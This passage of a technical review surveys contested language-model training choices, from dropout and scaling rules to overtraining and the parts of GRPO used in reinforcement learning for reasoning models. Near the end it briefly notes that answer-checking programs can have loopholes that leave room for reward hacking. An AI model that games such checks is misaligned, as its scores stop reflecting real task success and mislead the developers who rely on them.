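Liu, Ott and colleagues offered this explanation only as a possibility, because they did not know exactly what Devlin and colleagues had done. They also did not train a model on segment pairs without next-sentence prediction, which would have separated the two effects. Their comparison of formats left out QNLI, the one test where the original ablation had found a large loss. Their final model set records on four tasks, including QNLI, so a model can do well on QNLI without next-sentence prediction, but that model had several other advantages.

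The combination of next-sentence prediction and paired segments was unnecessary for BERT, and perhaps slightly harmful. Dropping it is a reversal in the strict sense, since the simpler recipe did at least as well. The original reason for the task was reasonable, but BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy at it, which suggests that it was too easy. Two segments from different documents usually have different topics, so a model can often spot a false pair without understanding how one sentence leads to the next. Later in 2019, Zhenzhong Lan and colleagues used a harder task in *ALBERT*. They took two consecutive segments from the same document, swapped them half the time, and trained the model to detect the swap. This improved scores on tests that involve several sentences.

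### Dropout

Dropout randomly switches off part of a network at each training step. In the version that most software uses, each affected value *h* becomes

0 with probability *p*, or *h*/(1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p*

The division keeps the average at *h*, so developers only need to turn dropout off when training ends. With *p* = 0.5, dropout sets about half the values to zero at each step and doubles the rest.

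Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. Because a unit can't rely on particular other units being present, it has to learn something useful by itself. For example, a network might memorise one training photograph through a combination of fifty features, but the combination fails whenever dropout removes a few of them. Training with dropout therefore favours features that are useful in many combinations.

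Dropout helped a great deal when networks trained on the same small dataset many times. When Melis and colleagues removed one form of it from the LSTMs they tested, the models did markedly worse. Developers of large language models have usually had so much text that they trained the models on most of it only once. A model can't easily memorise text from a single pass, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent, and its random noise still makes learning harder.

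Developers lowered the dropout rate as datasets grew. The original rate was 0.5. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and the reports on the LLaMA models do not mention dropout. Nobody had tested the change thoroughly until Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models with and without dropout in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (an epoch is one full pass over the training data).

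They trained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also trained Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, at two sizes, 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each size with rates of 0 and 0.3, and the larger one with 0.15 as well. Finally, they tested early dropout, which earlier research on image networks had recommended. It uses dropout for about the first third of training and then switches it off.

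Models trained without dropout did better on every measure of ability. They had lower loss on unseen text, and the Pythia models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. BERT answered more questions about passages correctly after fine-tuning and was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout also did worse than no dropout. At 1.4 billion parameters, a dropout rate of 0.3 increased the loss more than a rate of 0.15, averaged over three seeds.

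Liu, Bauer and Manning also tested how easily they could change facts stored in BERT. One editing method, which calculates small changes to the parameters, succeeded more often on the model trained without dropout. A second method, which changes the model's internal signals, worked equally well on both models. The researchers suspect that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact, so an edit is more likely to miss one.

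The BERT result is more convincing because the experiment used the original BERT's learning rate, which Devlin and colleagues had chosen for a recipe with dropout at 0.1. The settings therefore favoured dropout, yet training without it still gave better results. A dropout rate of 0.1 may have suited the original BERT, which made about 40 passes over its data, and still be a poor choice for a single pass.

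The Pythia result is less relevant to current practice because hardly any developer of large language models would use a dropout rate of 0.3. The paper presents most of its results as graphs without stating the size of the gaps, which makes the harm hard to compare with any margin. It also describes its BERT model as "base" in the main text and "large" in an appendix, and gives inconsistent figures for the length of the Pythia runs. At 1.4 billion parameters, the Pythia model is also small by current standards. The evidence supports calling dropout harmful for small language models that read their data once. For larger models, this is only a reasonable guess, which most developers had already made.

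### When the data runs short

Single-pass training is becoming less common because developers are running out of new high-quality text and so repeat what they have. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers follow a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that training on the same data for up to four passes is nearly as good as using new data, and that further passes help less.

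When training data is repeated, overfitting returns, and there is again a reason to use methods that prevent it. Fuzhao Xue and colleagues reported in 2023 that dropout greatly reduced the damage from repeated data, while most other remedies they tried did little. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues studied training with plenty of compute but very little text, 200 million tokens in their main experiments. More passes over the data and more parameters eventually made the models overfit. Much stronger weight decay prevented this, and the best value was about 30 times the usual one.

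Other results suggest that training on repeated data doesn't always require strong regularisation (methods like dropout and weight decay that limit overfitting). In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) repeated a small amount of specialised text at the end of pretraining. The text could be repeated up to 32 times before the models overfit, and changing the weight decay had a "small and noisy" effect. Kotha and Liang settled on 0.1, which is at the upper end of what developers normally use but far below the values that helped in the 2025 experiments. Their models had also been trained on a lot of ordinary text before the repetitions began.

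Spacing out the repetitions may have some of the same effect. Zuo and colleagues first measured how fast a model with 100 million parameters forgets. They compared a saved copy's loss on text it had recently been trained on with its loss on text it had never been trained on. The advantage for familiar text was largest after about 0.15 billion tokens of further training, and most of it was gone after 1 to 5 billion. The rate of forgetting was the same early and late in training.

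If a model has forgotten a text, training on it again should have almost the same effect as training on it the first time. To test this, researchers trained models on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with different amounts of web text, repeating each mixture in the same order. More web text meant a longer gap before the model saw the same mathematics again. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose with repetition, then fell.

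| Tokens between repetitions | Passes at which accuracy peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | about 30 |
| 0.95 billion | about 125 |
| 1.6 billion | about 175 |

Lengthening the gap to 3.2 billion tokens brought no further benefit. The spacing can't be the whole explanation, because adding a small amount of web text improved accuracy greatly while lengthening the gap only from 0.8 to 0.85 billion tokens. Variety in the data also seems to matter.

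These are early results from one very small model, and Zuo and colleagues did not vary dropout or weight decay, so we can't tell from this work whether spacing makes them unnecessary. But 175 passes is so far beyond the usual limit of four that the limit probably depends on how the data is arranged. The number of passes is the most important condition to state when judging whether dropout is needed. A developer who removes dropout because large models don't use it could be making a mistake if they train for ten passes on a small medical or legal collection.

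### How much text a model should read

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so doubling one means halving the other.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many small models, fitted curves to the losses, and concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use about 3.5 times more text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

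Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They modelled the loss as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. Minimising *L* for a fixed amount of compute *C* gives a best model size that grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)). The two exponents came out nearly equal, so parameters and text should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With 100 times more compute, each should grow tenfold. In practice this became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

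Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule at full scale. They trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring over 7 points higher on a broad test of academic knowledge, and it took a quarter of the compute to run. This was only one pair of models, but the gap was large.

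Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier rule's large error to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule and estimated how shorter runs would do from the loss at intermediate points. Halfway through such a schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they should have, so the best model size appeared too small at low budgets and seemed to grow too steeply as budgets increased.

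This plausible and widely repeated explanation seems to have been mostly wrong, although the conclusion held up, as it did with batch normalisation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 rule and then corrected its possible faults one by one. They traced the gap to three other causes: Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer out of the compute count, used a warm-up that was too long for small models, and not adjusted the optimiser's settings to the size of the model. With these corrected, the results agreed closely with the 2022 rule, and careful decay of the learning rate was not essential.

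Developers do not always follow the 2022 rule, because it counts only the compute used in training. Running a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations per token, so a smaller model is cheaper every time somebody uses it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama-2-7B was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, 13 times the recommended amount, and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Researchers call training beyond the recommended amount overtraining, although the base model keeps improving throughout.

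Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the rule to cases where a model gets several attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one attempt, a 700-million-parameter model can make 100. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the smaller model succeeds at least once 95% of the time. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best models under such a compute budget are far smaller, and trained on far more text, than models that follow the 20-token rule. They then trained such models and found that they outperformed models that followed the rule, even after supervised fine-tuning.

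All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on simple tasks. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is only useful when the right answer can be identified, for example by running the model's code. The study is still a good reason not to call long pretraining wasteful just because it breaks the 2022 rule. That rule is about reaching a given loss with the least compute, while the study is about completing tasks with the least compute.

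### When extra pretraining makes the finished model worse

Springer and colleagues reported a more serious problem than wasted compute: extra pretraining can improve the base model but still result in a worse model after fine-tuning. They took saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, searched for the best learning rate each time, and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

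The base model improved steadily all the way to 3 trillion tokens, but training on the last 700 billion, nearly a quarter of the total, made it perform worse after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed at roughly the level of the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

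When the researchers fine-tuned the same models to handle images, scores on the image task did not fall, though the models lost more of their other abilities. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be safe, or these may have been trained on too few tokens for their size to show the decline. At 3 trillion tokens, they had about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the small model.

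The comparison is also confounded because all the copies came from one run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later copies had trained on more text and at a lower learning rate. To remove this problem, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, each with its own learning rate schedule that ended at zero. They then added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, the damaged models' performance first improved with more pretraining and then got worse.

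A simplified network shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analysed a two-layer network without non-linear steps, which learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But each learned feature is also something that noise can disturb, and for noise of variance γ² in a network of width *d* this adds about 2*d*γ²σ to the loss. The net change from learning one more feature is

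2*d*γ²σ − σ² = σ(2*d*γ² − σ)

This is negative, meaning an improvement, only when σ is greater than 2*d*γ². Strong features meet this condition, but late in training the network learns weak ones that do more harm than good once the parameters are perturbed.

Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, though not randomly. In the small models, the same decline appeared after fine-tuning on several datasets, even with the learning rate that worked best for the new task. A lower rate could prevent the decline, but the models sometimes learned the new task less well.

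*EvoLM* (2025), from another group, reports a milder effect in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The benefits of pretraining, measured after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and some scores then fell. Levelling off is not the same as harm, and it happened far earlier than the decline in OLMo-1B. The point at which extra text stops helping seems to depend heavily on the task.

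### Length of training or the learning rate?

Several replies in 2026 suggest that developers can avoid much of the harm without cutting pretraining short. They concern sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the parameters move away from where training left them. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a group that includes three of the researchers behind the 2025 study, give a useful approximation. If fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance *r* in some direction, and the loss curves upwards in that direction with curvature κ, then the loss on the original pretraining text rises by about

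½ *r*²κ

A developer can therefore reduce forgetting by fine-tuning more gently, which makes *r* smaller, or by ending pretraining in a flatter region, where κ is smaller.

The learning rate matters in both fine-tuning and pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each, at several learning rates. Among copies that had learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. In pretraining, lower rates are the riskier ones. A high rate keeps training from settling in a narrow valley of the loss because each step would overshoot it, but training can settle there once the rate falls.

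SmolLM3's learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only at the end. The model's sharpness, which Rofin and colleagues estimated by adding noise to the parameters, was flat during the constant phase and jumped when the rate fell. The amount the model forgot in fine-tuning jumped at the same time. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, forgetting should have grown throughout. Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning rate decay drives overtraining more than the token count does, but they acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation.

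Springer and colleagues' small models all ended training with a learning rate of zero, yet their sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. The final learning rate alone can't explain this growth, but the learning rate over the whole run might, because longer runs spend more steps at low rates.

There is better evidence that decay itself does harm. Yano and colleagues found that models trained without decay were worse before fine-tuning but better after it. They repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The model without decay beat the best decaying schedule by 0.7 points after fine-tuning, and by 1.4 when they added midtraining on another 500 billion tokens. Decay also left models with two to three times the sharpness. The result shows that decay is harmful in long training, but long training might also do harm without decay, because they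 did not compare 2 trillion tokens with a shorter run under the same schedule.

Watts and colleagues tested three remedies on models with 20 to 150 million parameters. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter learning-rate decay both reduced forgetting. In one comparison, a decay over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest decay they tried, 5%, gave the best balance between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. The third remedy was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original parameters. This steers training away from places where small changes to the parameters sharply increase the loss.

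SAM produced similar or slightly worse base models. But fine-tuning them on computer code raised their loss on the original text by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for models trained without SAM. These models had 60 million parameters and were pretrained on 192 billion tokens, about as many per parameter as OLMo-1B. SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining. It also remained when the researchers compared models with the same pretraining loss, so SAM was not simply a slower form of training.

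SAM needs about twice the compute per step, which would add up to a lot over a whole run. Watts and colleagues therefore also took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used SAM only for a further 50 billion. Compared with ordinary midtraining, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and by 40% after compressing each parameter to four bits. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report the same trade-off with weight decay. Stronger weight decay in pretraining can make the base model worse but the fine-tuned model better.

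More pretraining under the usual schedule can therefore be harmful for a model with about a billion parameters and thousands of tokens per parameter, if the developer plans to fine-tune it. Whether the same is true of larger models is still unknown. This matters for models like Llama-3-8B, whose 1,900 tokens per parameter fall between the 430 that did no visible harm and the roughly 2,500 at which OLMo-1B began to decline. To decide when to stop, a developer can fine-tune a few copies of the model saved during pretraining, which takes little compute compared with the pretraining itself.

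## Disputed parts of reinforcement learning for reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and made famous a year later with the model DeepSeek-R1. Other groups copied it, and within months some were removing parts of it, though they disagreed about which parts to remove.

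### How GRPO works

The model writes several answers to one question, and the checking program scores each of them, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. GRPO converts the score *r*ᵢ of answer *i* into an advantage, which measures how well the answer did compared with the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's mean. In full, it adjusts the model to increase

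(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ [ min(ρᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*ᵢₜ ]

The sums run over the *G* answers and over the tokens *t* of each answer, and |*o*ᵢ| is the length of answer *i* in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer, and the clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *D*ᵢₜ measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen earlier copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

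Researchers dispute four parts of this recipe: the division by the standard deviation, the averaging over each answer's length (the 1/|*o*ᵢ|), the clipping, and the last term, called the KL penalty.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

If the model writes eight answers and only one is right, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33, so the right answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33 = 2.65. If four of the eight are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each right answer has an advantage of 1.0.

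| Right answers out of 8 | Right answer, with division | Wrong answer, with division | Right answer, no division | Wrong answer, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this a difficulty bias, because the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They proposed Dr. GRPO (GRPO "done right"), which removes both this division and the averaging over length. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the advantage Dr. GRPO computes for each answer is, up to a constant factor, the same as in an older method that compares each answer with the mean of the others.

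*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, exaggerates when it claims that GRPO "nearly whispers" about evenly split questions. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 when one answer is right and to 8 when four are right, so the evenly split question still has more influence in total. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so the division reduces the ratio between them from 2.3 to 1.5.

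There is a neat way to state what the division does. If *p* is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, training without the division increases the average of *p*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that with the division, large groups and no clipping, training instead increases the average of

2 arcsin √*p*

Raising *p* from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to this quantity, while raising it from 1% to 11%, or from 89% to 99%, adds 0.48. Whether this uneven weighting counts as a bias depends on the developer's aim. A developer who wants the highest average accuracy should not want it, but one who cares most about very hard questions might welcome the extra weight on gains when *p* is low, though not when it is high.

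The cleanest test of the division alone is in *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with and without the division and averaged accuracy over eight mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO with division | GRPO without division |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 |

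Dropping the division gained 0.3 or 0.4 points on each of the three models. If the division made no difference, all three would still score higher without it one time in eight by chance, so this is weak evidence that the division does harm and better evidence that it does little good.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in a much larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 processor-hours to test parts of the recipe, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They compared GRPO's division, division by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions, and no division. All three performed similarly, and the team kept the batch version because it was marginally better.

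The difficulty of the training questions may matter more than the formula. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics questions. On easy questions, the model soon gave nearly identical results every time, so the standard deviation shrank. Removing the division by the standard deviation then made training steadier and the model more accurate. On hard questions, removing it made almost no difference. They ran this test on a version that normalises over the whole batch, so it is only indirect evidence about GRPO's own division.

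The effect of dividing by the standard deviation also depends on the kind of score. With eight answers scored 0 or 1, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33, so the division can multiply an advantage by at most about three. Finer-grained scores have no such limit. If four answers score 0.50 and four score 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are +1 and −1, so training reacts to this trivial difference as strongly as if four answers had been right and four wrong.

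Liu, Yu and colleagues found this problem in their own method, which gives partial credit for the correct opening steps of a wrong answer. The division lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 points in all six of their comparisons. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to state how confident they are, drops the division for the same reason. The division is therefore probably unnecessary with right-or-wrong scores and harmful with at least some graded ones.

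### Averaging over the length of the answer

GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.005 when the answer has 200 tokens, but only −0.0005 when it has 2,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also favours short right answers over long ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the credit.

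The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, grew steadily longer during training. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspected that the averaging in GRPO caused some of the growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after scores had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, answer length levelled off and wrong answers were much shorter, while accuracy on five mathematics tests was about the same. They saw a similar difference in length with a Llama model that had been given extra mathematics pretraining.

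Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so this experiment does not separate their effects. The division by length is the obvious candidate to explain a difference in length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues did not test it alone. The removals also change the size of the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the standard deviation can shrink the loss nearly threefold with groups of eight, while dropping the division by length can make it thousands of times larger. Liu, Chen and colleagues divide by a fixed constant instead of the length, which avoids the most extreme changes, and optimisers such as AdamW cancel much of any constant change in scale. A careful comparison would still retune the learning rate for both methods.

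The practice of dividing the loss by response length seems to have spread by copying. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula contains no such averaging. Programmers had been doing it before GRPO existed. The researchers guess that the habit came from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless because developers pack text into blocks of equal length. In reinforcement learning, response lengths vary, so the division alters what the model learns.

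A popular alternative is to pool the tokens of all the answers to a question and give each token the same weight. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, included this among several changes to GRPO. The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above.

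| Recipe | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping bound | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Pool the tokens | 42% |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The full recipe beat the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for a model of the same size. Pooling the tokens added only one point, a difference that could easily come from changing the random seed. The researchers kept it mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. The order of the rows also matters, since each gain is measured on top of the changes above it.

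Liu, Liu and colleagues found that whether pooling or GRPO's own averaging works better depends on the starting model. Pooling worked better for the base model Qwen3-8B-Base, especially on hard questions. For Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, GRPO's averaging learned faster and ended with higher accuracy on most of the datasets. They suggest that a model which already reasons steadily gains nothing from weighting every token equally, as pooling does. This is plausible, but they list a single seed and present most results as smoothed curves, so it is hard to tell how large the difference is.

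### Clipping

Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With the usual ε of 0.2, raising a token's probability above 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the answer brings no further gain in the training objective. A token that started at 1% therefore reaches its limit at 1.2%, while clipping never stops a token that started at 90% from rising to 100%, because its limit would be 108%.

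*DAPO* reports that in early runs, the model's answers to a question became nearly identical and it stopped trying new approaches. The paper attributes this to the upper clipping bound of 1.2, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% per batch. The researchers raised that bound to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. Because the increases compound, a token whose probability grows 28% per batch needs about 16 batches to go from 1% to 50%, compared with about 22 at 20% per batch.

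Accuracy rose from 36% to 38% in their experiment, which began with a base model. Liu, Liu and colleagues, however, found that raising the bound did little for their base models, and sometimes hurt, but helped models that had already been through post-training. Among those, the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 1.28 and the 4-billion-parameter model at 1.32. The best setting for the smaller model may be higher, since 1.32 was the highest value they tried.

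The conflict may come from how often each group reused its data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that when the current model is the one that wrote the answers, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The *DAPO* team made 16 updates for each batch of answers, so by the last update the model had changed somewhat since writing them. The batch sizes Liu, Liu and colleagues give imply about one update per batch, and clipping applied only about 0.3% of the time in their base models, so it can't have mattered much there.

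Khatri and colleagues found that the upper bound is one of the few settings that change how good the model eventually becomes, not just how fast it gets there. Performance rose with the bound up to a point and then fell. They preferred another loss, CISPO, which the developers of the MiniMax-M1 model introduced. In GRPO, a token whose ratio has passed the limit drops out of the update. CISPO caps the token's weight but keeps it in the update, so rare tokens still contribute. Changing the cap from 4 to 5 or 8 made no significant difference, which is useful for a team that can't run a long search for the right setting.

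The usual form of clipping also fails to limit the penalty on some tokens in wrong answers. Suppose such a token has become five times more likely since the model wrote it. With an advantage of −1, the unclipped term is −5 and the clipped term is −1.2, and the formula takes the smaller number, −5. This term has no lower limit, so a few such tokens can dominate an update. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) adds a limit and reports better results than standard GRPO on Qwen3 base models. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) uses an older fix that would limit the term in this example to −3.

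Some limit on each update looks useful whenever developers reuse a batch several times, but other methods may well be replacing GRPO's version.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In GRPO, it compares the model being trained with a frozen reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. If the reference copy gives a token a probability of 25% and the trained model gives it 50%, the simplest estimate of the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. Multiplying this by the coefficient β gives a penalty of 0.028 when β is 0.04 and 0.0007 when β is 0.001. The second penalty is very small compared with an advantage of 1.

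The penalty for drifting from the reference copy comes from RLHF, where a second model scores answers by predicting people's preferences. That model is reliable only for text like its training data, so a model that drifts too far can find bad answers that score well. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that this reason for the penalty disappears when a program checks the answer, because a correct sum is correct however unusual the text around it. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed for the reference copy. *DAPO* gave a different reason for dropping it, that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started.

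Both arguments are reasonable, but they are not experimental evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to zero throughout their paper, and *DAPO*'s table of gains has no row for removing the penalty. Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out of the recipe they started from, in line with earlier reports on large training runs, and Liu, Liu and colleagues also set it to zero. These last two studies are among the most thorough of this kind of training, but they provide little evidence on whether the penalty helps, and dropping it seems to have become a habit much as using it did.

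Some evidence favours keeping the KL penalty. The NVIDIA project ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, far longer than usual at the time. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training relied on the KL penalty, on resetting the policy, and on controls that kept the model's answers varied. The small model rivalled larger ones on some tests. Because ProRL combined several measures for stability, its success does not show how much the penalty contributed.

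*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO with and without the KL penalty in small experiments where the model received a score only at the end of each attempt. GRPO learned the task with β at 0.04, but its error rose during training when the penalty was removed. These models were trained from scratch and had no earlier version to stay close to, so the penalty kept them near the copy that had just written the answers. This limits each update, much as clipping does, so the result is stronger evidence for limiting updates than for keeping a reasoning model close to its starting point.

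A very small penalty doesn't guarantee stability either. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001 and dropped the division by the standard deviation. They used three seeds for each model size and discarded unstable runs, which left two runs at 1.5 billion parameters and two at 3 billion. They kept all three runs at 7 billion, but average accuracy on puzzles with five numbers fell from 46% at its peak to 35% at the end. They had no comparison without the penalty, so it may have helped a little or not at all.

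The best evidence that the KL penalty is unnecessary comes from Khatri and colleagues' longest run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model without the penalty for 7,400 steps, about 3.5 times as long as ProRL, and training did not break down. The penalty is therefore not necessary for long, stable training on mathematics with a reliable checker. The run provides little evidence about whether the penalty helps preserve abilities that the training does not exercise, which is the other reason a developer might use it. Khatri and colleagues measured mathematics and programming, and a model could improve at both while getting worse at something else. The programs that check answers can also have loopholes, so some risk of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) remains.

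### Why careful groups disagree

Most of these groups tested their changes on Qwen models, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the gains measured on these models can depend heavily on the template, a fixed piece of text that developers usually wrap around a question to tell the model how to respond. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five mathematics tests with the template from DeepSeek's work and 33.1% with no template. Given suitable training questions, reinforcement learning raised both scores to about 40%, a gain of about 32 points with the template but only 7 without it. Most of the larger gain came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed, so a change to GRPO that speeds up this recovery may not help a model that never needed it.

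The length of the run matters as well. Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve as training uses more compute *C*:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the share solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling the model approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The final recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, with *C*ₘ at 2,542 processor-hours and *B* at 1.92. By this formula, it had made 90% of its total gain after 8,000 processor-hours and 97% after 16,000.

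A short experiment can't distinguish a change that raises a model's performance ceiling from one that only gets the model there sooner, and it can make the better option look worse. When Khatri and colleagues used larger batches, the model improved more slowly at first, but its ceiling rose to 0.645.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" tests ScaleRL by undoing one choice at a time and training each version for 16,000 processor-hours. One version restored GRPO's division by each question's standard deviation, and another restored its averaging over each answer. All the performance ceilings were within 0.02 of each other, the margin of error estimated from three repeated runs. Undoing a choice mostly made training slightly less efficient. For that recipe and model, neither disputed normalisation has a large effect on the final result, though noise could hide an effect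 of one or two points.

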